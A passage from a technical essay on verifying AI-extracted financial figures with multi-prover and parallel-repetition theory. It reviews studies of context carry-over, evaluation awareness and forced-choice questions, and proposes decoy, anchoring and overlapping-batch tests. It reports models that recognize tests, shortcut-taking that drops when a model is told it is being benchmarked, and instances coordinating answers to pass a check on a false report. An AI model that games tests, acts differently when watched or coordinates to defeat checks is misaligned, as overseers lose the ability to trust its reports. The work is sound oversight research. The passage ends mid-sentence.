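Using more than two instances makes the guarantee much weaker. An analyst might, for example, ask three instances for one figure each and check whether the figures add up. *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues, 2025) describes repetition as well understood for two players but much less so for three or more. The chance of passing is known to fall exponentially if the verifier's possible sets of questions are *connected*, meaning that one can get from any set to any other by changing one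 player's question at a time. Sums in accounts usually fail this condition, because two sums seldom have two of their three figures in common.

Bhangale and colleagues prove a bound for a wider class of three-player games, but it shrinks only as fast as $1/(\log\log\cdots\log n)$, with a fixed number of logarithms. Even with a single logarithm to base 2, lowering the bound to 1 percent would take $2^{100}$ checks. In practice, a batch divided among three instances may be just as hard to cheat on as one divided between two, but an analyst who wants a proof should use two.

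## What sharing a context does to a model's answers

Most evidence on how the rest of the context affects real models' answers comes from studies done for other purposes, such as simulating opinion surveys or getting a model to correct its own work.

A shared context can change a model's answers in two ways. In *carry-over*, earlier answers influence later ones. In *recognition*, the model infers from the questions together what they are for, and answers differently as a result. Hiding the earlier answers prevents carry-over, but the model can still recognize a test from the questions alone.

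### Answers that fit together too well

In a simulated survey, a language model answers as if it were a person with a given profile. To save money, researchers sometimes request dozens of these simulated people at once. Robinson (2026) tested how this affects the results in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*.

The main experiment used 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey, 100 from each of twenty countries. For each person, the model received ten background characteristics and three examples of other people's real answers. It had to produce nineteen numbers, including the person's income, well-being and trust in institutions. Each request covered either one person or ten, with the same profiles, examples, questions and settings in both cases. In a request for ten people, the model's context already contained nine sets of answers when it answered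 for the last person.

Nineteen variables form 171 pairs. For each pair, Robinson compared the correlation among simulated people within a country with the correlation among real respondents.

| Model | Average error, one person per request | Average error, ten per request | Average strength of correlation, one per request | Average strength of correlation, ten per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
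| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.183 | 0.278 | 0.360 | 0.459 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.187 | 0.415 | 0.355 | 0.596 |

Across three runs, the error rose by 48 to 58 percent for Qwen and by 114 to 127 percent for Llama. The average strength among real people was 0.193, so both models exaggerated the relationships even with one person per request, and batching made them exaggerate more. The models still ranked the relationships by strength in much the same order as the human data. When Robinson shrank each set of correlations by the single factor that made it best fit the human data, the error was about 0.10 for both request sizes.

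Each variable's distribution was slightly closer to the human data when the model answered for ten people at once, so someone who looked at one variable at a time would have concluded that batching helped.

Robinson proposes a standard for such requests called *request-partition invariance*. Splitting the same profiles among requests in a different way should not materially change the results for the population, apart from random variation. An overseer would like something similar for questions: the answers should not depend on how the questions are grouped. If $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ are the answers to $n$ questions about a filing, a strict version of this requirement is

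$$\Pr[a_1, \ldots, a_n \mid \text{one batch}] = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr[a_i \mid \text{question } i \text{ alone}]$$

Measuring each answer's accuracy is not enough to test this. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of misreading thousands as millions. If an analyst asks for twenty figures in twenty fresh contexts, at least one answer is wrong 64 percent of the time. In a batch, the model might settle on a scale at the first question and keep to it. Then all twenty answers are wrong 5 percent of the time and right otherwise. Each answer is right 95 percent of the time in both arrangements, but the batch is far less likely to contain an error the analyst could notice. The failures coincide, as they do in Feige's game, although this model isn't trying to pass a test.

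### Changing only the earlier answers

A longer request contains more profiles as well as more earlier answers, so comparing requests of different sizes doesn't prove that those answers are responsible. Robinson therefore wrote the first nine people's answers and let the model generate only the tenth. In the version based on a US health survey, each of the nine had a body mass index and daily minutes spent sitting. One arrangement paired high body mass indexes with long sitting times, and another paired them with short ones. The nine people had identical profiles, and both arrangements used the same two lists of values, so only the pairing differed.

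When the pairing changed from positive to negative, the correlation among the generated tenth people fell from 0.963 to −0.670 for Qwen and from 0.837 to −0.329 for Llama. In a second version, which used trust in parliament and trust in the courts, the correlation fell from 0.985 to −0.647 for Qwen and from 0.725 to 0.041 for Llama. The experiment doesn't establish how the models did this. They might have worked out the relationship between the two variables or continued each list of numbers separately.

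In a further experiment, the model generated all the answers itself, but the earlier ones were hidden before it answered for the person of interest. This lowered the error in the correlations every time.

| Model and data | Person's place in the request | Error with earlier answers visible | Error with earlier answers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, health | Second | 0.324 | 0.213 |
| Qwen, health | Fifth | 0.374 | 0.210 |
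| Qwen, health | Tenth | 0.367 | 0.197 |
| Llama, health | Tenth | 0.577 | 0.300 |
| Qwen, income and work | Tenth | 0.166 | 0.103 |

Hiding the answers also made the distributions of single variables worse in every setting, by 8 to 11 percent for Qwen on the health data. Some of the improvement may simply reflect weaker correlations. Llama matched the human pattern of strong and weak relationships slightly less well when the answers were hidden than when they were visible.

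The most surprising result is that seeing one earlier person's answers increased the error for the second person, even though one person's answers cannot show a correlation. A model can apparently be influenced by its context without first finding a statistical pattern in it.

A company's filing states its revenue, whereas a simulated survey respondent has no true income, so an answer the model can look up in a filing probably depends less on the other answers in the context. But some readings require judgment, such as which column is the current year or whether a figure includes a discontinued business, and there an earlier choice could easily determine a later one. This is a problem for an overseer because sharing a context made the answers fit together more closely than the facts warranted, and a consistency check rewards answers that fit together.

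### Several questions about one subject

Robinson grouped different people, whereas an analyst who batches questions about a filing is grouping questions about one subject. The evidence on grouping questions is more mixed. In Li and colleagues' experiments with four models and four surveys, batching related questions about the same respondent generally made the predictions more accurate. The model may have used its earlier answers well, but the batches also let questions share a larger pool of the respondent's real answers, so we can't tell from the gain how much the model's own answers contributed. Kreutner and colleagues mention similar evidence from another field, where models classified the moral content of texts better when given several tasks in one prompt.

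Robinson cites two further studies from 2026 with conflicting results. Lam and colleagues found advantages in asking one simulated respondent's questions together, but Choi and colleagues found that separate prompts better reproduced the relationships between answers.

These findings can all be true, because an answer can become more accurate and less independent at the same time. If the model correctly reads the units in the first question of a batch and applies them throughout, its accuracy goes up. That is a good reason to batch for someone who only wants the figures. But anyone checking whether the figures are right gets only one test of how the model read the units, even from twenty answers, because they all rest on the same reading.

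### Mistakes that stay in the context

The same mechanism becomes harmful when the first answer is wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems in mathematics, science, programming and puzzle solving. The models solved each problem either from scratch or after reading one or two failed attempts, which they were told to verify before writing their own solution. Reading the failed attempts typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points.

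The drop varied considerably. On 21 difficult problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament, one failed attempt lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 91.1 to 84.8 percent and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B's from 58.6 to 20.5 percent. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4 percent. Newer models may resist this even better, but the researchers tested the commercial models only on competition mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues told models that the attempt in their context was wrong and that they should not copy its answer, but accuracy still dropped on most of the tests. Some models did much better when they recognized the error themselves, though GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its usual accuracy.

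The researchers used the Game of 24 to see what the models took from the failed attempts. In this game, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, and a program can represent any solution as a tree of operations. The researchers measured how far apart two solutions were by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions that a model wrote after seeing a failed attempt were closer to that attempt than solutions it wrote from scratch, so the models were reusing part of its structure.

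These attempts were at the same problem the model then had to solve. Unrelated questions in a batch would probably cause less trouble. But a batch of accounting checks uses the same figures repeatedly, because the sums overlap. If A misreads a division's revenue in its third answer, the wrong number is still in the context when A reaches the eleventh question, which is about another sum that includes that revenue.

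An older method for reducing factual errors shows what happens when the overseer removes the earlier answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model write a draft, write questions that would test the draft, answer them, and then revise. They compared three ways of answering the questions:

- In the joint version, the draft, the questions and the answers were all in one context.
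- In the two-step version, the model saw all the questions together but no longer saw the draft.
- In the factored version, each question had its own context, again without the draft.

The table gives results for Llama 65B, a model from early 2023. The list columns show the percentage of listed items that were correct. The other two columns give overall scores out of 100, one for short answers and one for the factual accuracy of biographies.

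| Method | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Short answers | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17 | 12 | 39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29 | 15 | 46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36 | 21 | not reported | not reported |
| Factored | 32 | 22 | 48 | 63.7 |

Separate prompts beat the joint version on all four tasks, which Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute to the model's tendency to repeat errors in its context. The comparison between the last two rows is more relevant to batches. With the draft hidden, giving each question its own context lowered the score on one kind of list by four points and raised it by one on the other. Neither difference is clear with only about 55 test prompts of each kind. Most of the benefit seems to have come from hiding the draft, and little from separating the questions.

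The researchers also report that only about 17 percent of the names in the original lists were correct, whereas the model correctly answered about 70 percent of the questions about individual names. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, then correctly gave her birthplace as Chicago when asked directly. The two percentages measure different tasks, and recalling a given person's birthplace is easier than listing people born in a given city. They still suggest a precaution for the analyst, which is to give the instances the filing without the extracted table.

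### A fresh session for reviewing

If old answers contaminate new ones, a model should also review its work better in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, March 2026) reported this effect. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them, either in the session that had produced them or in a fresh one that contained only the finished piece. Reviews were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Fresh-session reviews scored 37.2 percent and same-session reviews 25.7 percent, a significant difference (p = 0.008).

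That test used only the first of three runs. Song later went back to the records and found that one of the same-session runs was unreliable: 92 percent of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have come from the model. Without that run, the averages were 28.6 percent for fresh sessions and 27.1 percent for same-session reviews, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.26), though it would have been if the run had been included.

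*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a reanalysis from October, gives the same figures and points out a problem with the comparison. The fresh session also left out the original request, so two things changed at once. A fresh session that included the request scored 23.8 percent, below the same-session reviews.

A stronger result came from having the model review its work a second time in the same session, with its first review still visible. The model scored 21.7 percent, significantly worse than in a fresh session (p = 0.004). The two conditions also used different languages for the review, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that a second review adds little when the model can see its first.

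These experiments make carry-over hard to doubt, but its size depends heavily on the model and the task. Robinson provides the best evidence of cause and effect, because only the pairing of the earlier values changed. In the review experiment, a plausible benefit of fresh contexts shrank when it was re-examined. An analyst can't apply a figure from any of these studies to company accounts.

### What the batch gives away

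Recognition has a longer history, and the clearest experiment on batch size is now a few years old. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models from 2023 and early 2024 a standard 100-item personality questionnaire, with each item rated from 1 to 5. They varied the batch size from 1 to 20 items and started a new session for each batch.

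As the batches grew, the answers moved toward what people consider desirable. GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 with one item at a time to 2.02 with twenty, and its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20. Its scores for the five personality traits shifted by an average of 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Other models moved less. Between batches of one and ten, Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 2 by 0.18.

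Carry-over could explain this too, since a model that has just called itself calm may give later answers that match. Two further tests suggest that recognizing the survey played a part. Given five random items and asked where they came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey, its answers shifted even with a single item, when there were no earlier answers to carry over. The shift was about as large as with five items and no explanation.

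This matters for coordinated strategies like the one for three divisions, where an instance had to infer its role from its batch. Salecha and colleagues show that a model can infer the purpose of a batch from a handful of questions and adjust its answers, though they used a personality survey, which is far more familiar than an accounting check.

Disguising the purpose of each question may not be enough to get ordinary answers. Social scientists often ask people to judge short descriptions of invented persons, partly to hide which prejudice they are studying. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave four such studies to people and to eleven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Human respondents rated people from predominantly Muslim countries less favorably, whereas some models rated Syrians significantly better than Poles or Ukrainians. The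 effect was strongest in models trained to follow instructions, and Weeber and colleagues suspect that merely mentioning a disadvantaged group triggers it. Their results show that socially desirable answers persist in newer models, but they did not test whether batches make such answers more common, because they did not vary the number of questions per prompt.

### Newer models and tests

Recent work on recognition mostly concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Models now suspect this very often. In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in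 AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than expected.

The trend spans companies and countries. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

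A high rate of suspicion during tests is hard to interpret without the rate during ordinary work, because a model that suspects a test everywhere cannot use its suspicion to behave differently in tests. The overseer needs to know whether the suspicion changes the answers, and there is less evidence about this. Anthropic had an automated investigator examine Mythos 5.2's internal states during its audits, and a second model scored the results. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a score of 6 or more out of 10 means that awareness of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. But the published results include little information about which way the choices changed or by how much, which cheema argues makes it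 difficult to know how far to discount the audits.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports one small experiment that did measure the change. Claude Fable models worked on a task that offered a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the prompt began with a single line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made hardly any difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). The post covers a couple of days' work on one environment and describes its results as very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a different task with exploitable flaws, so being in a test did not reliably make it honest.

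If a batch can give the model the same information as that one line, its effect on the analyst depends on how the model uses that information. A model that only becomes more careful will correct some of its figures when the analyst asks about them, and the contradictions between its replies and the report will expose the errors. Recognition therefore helps the analyst check an existing report, but it misleads an analyst who uses the batch to judge how well the model will extract the next thousand figures, when nobody is asking questions. A model that is trying to get the report accepted can tell from the batch which figures it has to keep consistent.

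### Dependence and intent

A strategy counts as coordinated whatever the model's reasons for it, so the bounds cover a model that becomes consistent without planning to as well as one that plans it. The experiments on real models show that answers depend on one another, but none of them by itself shows a model planning joint answers to defeat a check.

Some of these results suggest that a shared context can affect a model's answers without the model planning it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the models had every reason to solve the problem correctly, yet the failed attempts still made them do worse. The simulated respondents had no check to pass. The result for the benchmark line looks more like a deliberate change of behavior, but it concerns a single task and doesn't show whether models fit several answers together.

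If the dependence between a model's answers is a habit, the analyst can measure it on accounts whose figures are already known and expect roughly the same behavior on similar accounts. But a model that plans its answers might recognize the test, answer independently during it, and then coordinate its answers when it has a false report to defend.

In experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, copies of a model gave matching answers when a reward depended on it. These experiments come closer to testing for a plan, but they measured coordination on a single answer, and a direct test would have to involve several checks at once. Feige's game would suit such a test well, because players win one of two copies of the game on average whether they play them separately or use the coordinated strategy. They therefore have no reason to coordinate if each win counts separately, but coordinating doubles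 their chance of success if only winning both copies counts.

An experimenter could explain one of these two scoring rules to 200 pairs of instances and the other to another 200 pairs. Each group would get about 50 double wins if the instances played separately, and about 100 if they used the coordinated strategy. If the number rose toward 100 only among the instances that needed a double win, that would be good evidence of planning, because their contexts were otherwise the same. Habit would better explain a high number in both groups.

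The solution might be in a model's training data, so the experimenter should disguise the game or invent a new one with the same structure. Even then, success would only show that the model can coordinate when given the puzzle. To test whether it would coordinate unprompted, the experimenter would have to give it a false report to defend and leave it to find the strategy itself.

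## Limiting the answers and adding decoy questions

An analyst who must send questions in batches can still decide how long the answers may be, whether every question counts, and how to word and select the questions. Some of these choices make the answers harder to coordinate but weaken each check, so the analyst needs to know when the gain outweighs the loss.

### Asking for one bit

Longer answers give provers more room to coordinate. In the accounts check, B gives a ten-bit figure. The analyst could instead pick a random subset of its bits and ask B for their *parity*, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. A still gives three whole figures, and the analyst computes the matching parity from A's answer.

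Suppose A gives a total of 110, which is 0001101110 in binary, and B's table has 100, or 0001100100, which differs in two digits. Their parities differ if the random subset includes exactly one of those two digits, which happens half the time. Any two different figures have different parities half the time, however many digits they differ in. The analyst therefore catches each discrepancy half as often as before. A false report now fails with probability at least 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the bound on the value rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

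This calculation assumes that B works out its parities from a single number for each figure, but B can do better. If three sums require three different values for the same figure, B can give the parity that at least two of the values share. With suitable values, its reply matches each value's parity 75 percent of the time. If B used only one of the values, its reply would always match that value's parity and would match each of the other two half the time, an average of 67 percent.

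A bound that covers every strategy is slightly weaker. For a given figure, let $c(u)$ be 1 if B's replies match the parities of the value $u$ every time, 0 if they match half the time, and in proportion otherwise. Then:

1. By a standard identity (Parseval's), the squares $c(u)^2$ add up to 1 over all 1,024 values. They can therefore serve as probabilities for drawing a random table of figures. This table contains the false claim, because B has to give the claim's parities, so on average it breaks at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the sums.
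2. If A's three figures for some sum have coefficients $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, the random table contains all three with probability $(c_1c_2c_3)^2$, and the sum then holds. The average of $(c_1c_2c_3)^2$ over the sums is therefore at most $1-\varepsilon$.
3. The check on that sum passes with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{6}(c_1+c_2+c_3)$. Since $c_1+c_2+c_3 \le 2 + |c_1c_2c_3|$, the value is at most

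$$1 - \frac{1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}}{6}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this is about 0.973.

Whether a shorter answer is worth a weaker check depends on which theorem the analyst uses. The accounts check is a projection game, so its bound doesn't depend on answer length, and shortening B's answer doesn't improve it. By Dinur and Steurer's formula, a batch needs 6,641 checks to bring the bound down to 1 percent if the game's value is 0.9, 28,009 if it is 0.95, and about 97,000 if it is 0.973.

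For games without the projection property, Holenstein's bound depends on both answer length and the cube of $1-v$. Halving $1-v$ multiplies the number of checks by eight, so the answers must become more than eight times shorter for the total to fall. Shortening them from ten bits to one is just enough. If the analyst ignores the projection property and counts only the information that links the two answers, the requirement falls from 276 million checks to 221 million with a value of 0.95, but rises to about 1.4 billion with a value of 0.973.

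There is much more reason to shorten answers when they are free text. A reply of fifty tokens can carry about 830 bits, while a choice among four fixed options carries two. Reducing each reply to a parity would be useless here, because two honest instances word their explanations differently and their parities would differ half the time. Fixed options avoid this problem, but the analyst loses explanations that might have revealed a mistake.

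Short answers also don't prevent some coordinated strategies, such as those for Fortnow's game and Raz's ring. An honest model may miscount binary digits, so a parity check will probably reject some true reports.

### Questions that do not count

The analyst can also include questions whose answers don't affect the result. In the early 1990s, nobody had yet proved a useful bound on how quickly repetition reduces the value of an arbitrary two-prover game. In *Two Prover Protocols* (1994), Feige and Kilian avoided this problem by changing the game before repeating it.

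Their later version, from 2000, is called a *miss-match* game. It starts from any check in which A gets a question $x$ and B gets a question $y$:

1. The verifier draws $x$ and $y$ as usual but sends both to A, which has to answer both.
2. The verifier sends B either $x$, $y$ or a null question, each with probability 1/3.
3. If B got the null question, the verifier accepts. Otherwise, A's two answers must satisfy the original rule, and B's answer must equal A's answer to the same question.

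If the original check has value $v$, the new one has value $(2+v)/3$. B's replies amount to a plan for the original check, and that plan works with probability at most $v$. When the plan fails, A has to change at least one of the two answers, and the verifier asks B about that one a third of the time.

The accounts check already resembles this, since A gives all the figures in a sum and B gives one of them. The analyst only has to add the null question, asking B for the total, the first part, the second part or nothing, each with probability 1/4. The false report fails with probability at least $0.3 \times 1/4 = 0.075$, so the value is at most 0.925.

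The 1994 version, *confuse or compare*, shows more clearly why decoy questions hinder coordination. Half the time, the analyst sends B a figure from a different, independently drawn sum and ignores the answers. B cannot tell these decoys from the questions that count. In a batch of forty, about twenty are decoys, and A has not seen any of the sums they come from.

Suppose B lets its answer about one company's revenue depend on the other questions in its batch. To coordinate with A this way, B would need to use only the questions A has also seen, but it can't tell which those are. If its answer depends on the decoys, A can't predict it and will often fail to match it. If its answer doesn't depend on the decoys, B is answering much as it would if the analyst had asked that question alone, so the limit for a single check applies.

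Feige and Kilian turn this into a proof by showing that one more of B's questions, chosen at random, usually helps very little in predicting a given list of B's answers. It follows that, for some suitable number of questions, most groups of that size are such that either no list of B's answers is likely enough for A to match, or the answers B has already given, together with the next question, nearly determine B's next answer.

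Null questions work a little differently because B can identify which of its questions are null. A can't, so it can't determine which questions B can use to coordinate.

For confuse-or-compare games, the number of copies needed to bring the chance of passing down to $\delta$ is at most polynomial in $1/(1-v)$ and $1/\delta$, and does not depend on the length of the questions. The result for miss-match games is similar. These guarantees are much weaker than exponential decay, under which going from a 10 percent chance to 1 percent takes about twice as many copies. If the chance fell only like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of copies, the same reduction would take a hundred times as many.

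Raz later proved that the chance of passing falls exponentially with the size of the batch in every two-prover game, so two instances no longer need decoys for a guarantee. In the accounts check, decoys weaken the provable guarantee, as the table shows. All the numbers in the table are for reducing the chance of passing to 1 percent.

| What the analyst asks B for | Bound on the value | Independent checks | Batched checks (Dinur and Steurer) |
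|---|---|---|---|
| The whole figure | 0.9 | 44 | 6,641 |
| The whole figure, or nothing a quarter of the time | 0.925 | 60 | 12,126 |
| A parity, if B keeps to one number per figure | 0.95 | 90 | 28,009 |
| A parity, whatever B does | 0.973 | 167 | about 97,000 |

The row with null questions is for the case where B must leave the null question blank, so there is still only one acceptable reply. If the decoys are real questions, any reply from B passes, so the check is no longer a projection game and the bound in the last column no longer applies.

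Decoys might still make coordination harder for an actual model than these bounds suggest. An analyst could test this by planting errors in known accounts and comparing batches with and without decoys.

### Anchoring

The case for null questions is stronger with three or more instances, where the general theory gives few results. *Anchoring games for parallel repetition* (Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen, 2015) introduced a simpler change called *anchoring*. The verifier draws the questions as usual, then independently replaces each player's question with a null symbol with probability $\alpha$. The verifier accepts if any player gets the null symbol, and otherwise applies the original rule.

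For two players, Bavarian and colleagues choose $\alpha = 1 - \sqrt{3}/2$, or about 13 percent. Both questions then survive with probability 3/4, so the new value is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4}v$$

For $v = 0.9$ this is again 0.925. They prove that when $v = 1-\varepsilon$, the chance of passing $n$ anchored copies is at most $\exp(-\Omega(\varepsilon^3 n))$, for any fixed number of players. The unspecified constant in the exponent depends on the number of players and the number of possible answers.

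The null symbols help because they break some of the links between the players' questions. When three players make up the imaginary batch used in these proofs, each must know enough about it to fill in its own part. All three must also agree on everything they share without knowing one another's questions. In an anchored game, a player who gets a null symbol learns nothing from it about the others' questions in that copy, which gives the proof a common starting point.

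To anchor the earlier check on whether three instances' figures add up, the analyst replaces each question with a null one about 9 percent of the time, so all three real questions remain in three quarters of the checks. The chance of passing every check then falls exponentially with the number of checks, provided the original check's value is below 1. The constant is unknown, so the analyst can't calculate how many checks to run. A quarter of the checks produce no evidence, and a false report whose figures all add up still passes every time.

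### Hiding the favored answer

The wording of a question can reveal which answer the analyst expects. For example, "Is the group's revenue 110?" reveals the figure in the report, so a model could help the report pass just by answering yes.

Personality tests have the same problem, because people who want to make a good impression can agree with every flattering statement. Psychologists sometimes use *forced-choice* questions, which ask the person to choose between two statements that sound equally good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried this with nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people whose personality scores the researchers had set in advance.

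GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first rated how desirable each statement was from 1 to 9. An optimization program then arranged 60 statements into 30 pairs, so that the two statements in each pair were about different traits and their ratings differed by at most 0.18 points. The models either rated all 60 statements separately or said which statement in each pair was more accurate and by how much. They did this once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression.

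Nine models and five traits gave 45 comparisons between the two instructions. All 45 showed a significant shift toward the desirable answer when the models rated statements separately, but only four did with matched pairs. Some models still shifted noticeably with the pairs, which also recovered the assigned personalities less accurately, although most correlations with the true scores stayed at 0.5 or higher. Okada and colleagues note that the comparison may be unfair to the pairs because they produced 30 answers instead of 60. Fewer answers also make the scores noisier, which could explain some of the drop in significant shifts.

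For questions about financial accounts, the analyst could offer two numbers, in random order, that would look equally plausible to a careless reader. In Nandula's example of Bank of America's derivatives, the analyst would ask whether the change for the first nine months of 2025 was 3,145 million or −2,874 million.

An open question, such as "What was the change?", hides the report's answer as well as a forced choice does, and a guess is much less likely to pass. Open questions are usually better for figures. Forced choice is more useful for judgments, such as whether a business counts as discontinued, where the analyst can describe both readings in equally neutral terms. But good alternatives for a forced choice take work to find, and a guess still passes half the time.

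Neutral wording does not lower $v$, which already accounts for provers that know the report. The models in the experiment were trying to look good, as instructed, and the pairs made that hard. A model that read the wrong column when it wrote the report may read the same column again, no matter how neutral the question is.

### Drawing the questions afresh

The theorems on batches assume that the analyst draws every check independently. Preparing a limited set of batches and reusing them saves effort, but the analyst can lose the benefit of asking many questions.

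Suppose the analyst prepares 1,000 batches of 44 checks each and picks one at random for every report. If A knows the prepared set, the list of 44 sums it sees almost certainly identifies the batch, and with it the figure B has to give in each check. A can then make every sum add up by changing a figure that B won't be asked about, so the false report always passes. With fresh draws, each list of 44 sums could be paired with any of $3^{44}$ lists of figures.

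The analyst could keep A uncertain by preparing several lists of figures for each list of sums. In 1995, Feige and Kilian proved that such economies still fail for a large class of games. Moshkovitz, Ramnarayan and Yuen (2016), in *A No-Go Theorem for Derandomized Parallel Repetition*, explain the argument for the case where choosing a whole batch takes only slightly more random bits than choosing one check. In terms of accounts, suppose that every sum has three figures and no figure appears in more than four sums:

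1. In the first check, A guesses which of the three figures B received, and B guesses which of up to four sums A received. Both are right with probability at least 1/12.
2. If they are right, they both know the first check completely. Since the analyst used so few random bits, only a small number of possibilities remain for the other checks.
3. If the game is *soft*, some strategy passes every check in any set that small. The provers agree on one in advance and use it.

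A set of accounts is soft if the provers can reconcile the false claim with any small group of sums but not with all the sums together. With soft accounts, the false report passes with probability at least 1/12, whether the batch has 20 checks or 2,000.

With more random bits, the limit becomes less serious. If there are $N$ possible checks, the general theorem applies when some strategy passes any $N^{\varepsilon}$ of them, where $\varepsilon$ here measures softness. If a question to either prover leaves at most $d$ possibilities for the other's question, and the verifier uses at most $c\log N$ random bits, the chance of passing is at least

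$$(2d)^{-4c^2/\varepsilon^2}$$

for any number of checks. With $d = 4$, $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and $c = 1.5$, this is less than one in $10^{32}$, far too low to worry an analyst. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every reused set is unsafe, but an analyst who reuses one needs a separate argument that it is safe.

Feige and Kilian's argument depends on $d$ being small, because otherwise the provers can't guess each other's questions. Moshkovitz and colleagues studied games where $d$ is large. They proved that a certain type of argument, used in nearly all known proofs of parallel repetition, including Raz's, cannot work when the set of batches is almost as small as the set of single checks. They could not rule out every way of saving randomness, because someone could hide a much harder game inside an easy one and let the repetition reveal it.

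*Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and Vyas, 2024) gets around this obstacle by first rebuilding the game on a *high-dimensional expander*, a sparse network that is very well connected even within small neighborhoods. This makes it possible to choose a small set of batches that still reduces the chance of passing to any fixed level. The final game is larger than the original problem by a factor of only a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. *Low-soundness direct-product testers and PCPs from Kaufman--Oppenheim complexes* (2025) gives a more elementary version of one of the main components. A small set of batches can therefore work if it has the right structure, but a company's sums don't already have that structure.

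Theorists want to save random bits because the size of the games they construct grows exponentially with the number of bits. An analyst doesn't have this problem. With 1,000 sums and three figures in each, there are 3,000 possible checks, and drawing 44 of them takes about 510 random bits, which a computer can produce instantly.

Known-answer questions will probably be reused, because somebody has to look up each answer. If the analyst uses the same fifty looked-up figures in every test, a model that has learned which ones they are can report those fifty correctly and lie about the rest. Replacing some of them each time takes a few more lookups. Drawing new questions keeps the model from preparing for a particular batch, but it can still coordinate its answers once it has read the questions.

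## Comparing the answers that overlapping batches share

An analyst can test whether a model fits its answers to the rest of a batch by asking the same question in two different batches, each run in a separate context. If the model gives a company's revenue as 110 in one batch and 100 in the other, its answer depended on something besides the question.

Ideally, the model gives each question the same answer whatever else is in the batch. Let $F(S)$ be the model's answers to a batch $S$ of $k$ questions. Computer scientists call $F$ a *direct product* if there is a single table $g$ such that

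$$F(x_1, \ldots, x_k) = \big(g(x_1), \ldots, g(x_k)\big)$$

for every batch. Rewinding forces a model to have such a table. A model that sees a whole batch need not have one, but if a test shows that it does, the analyst can treat each check as if the model had answered it alone. Thirteen sums in one batch are then as strong a test as thirteen sums checked by rewinding.

### The two-batch and three-batch tests

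Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson (2009), in *New Direct-Product Testers and 2-Query PCPs*, analyzed two tests for this property. The two-batch test works as follows:

1. The analyst draws $k$ questions at random for the first batch and picks about $\sqrt{k}$ of them at random to share.
2. The second batch contains the shared questions and $k - \sqrt{k}$ new ones, also drawn at random.
3. The analyst sends each batch to a fresh context.
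4. The test passes if the two instances give the same answers to all the shared questions.

With $k = 25$, the batches share five questions. The three-batch test adds two steps:

5. The third batch contains the twenty questions that were new in the second batch and five further new ones.
6. The test passes only if the second and third batches also agree on those twenty questions.

The three-batch test therefore compares every answer in the second batch with an answer from another context.

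An instance can't identify which of its questions are shared, because each batch on its own is 25 random questions. For the same reason, the analyst can build the test into batches that the model would have to answer anyway.

### A model with two tables

Suppose the model has two conflicting tables, one from this year's column and one from last year's, and uses one at random for each batch. If the tables differ on every question, the two-batch test passes only when both instances use the same table, which happens half the time. The three-batch test passes only when all three use the same one, which happens a quarter of the time.

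Now suppose the tables differ on only 10 percent of the questions. Two instances with different tables still agree on five shared questions with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and on twenty with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. The pass rates are

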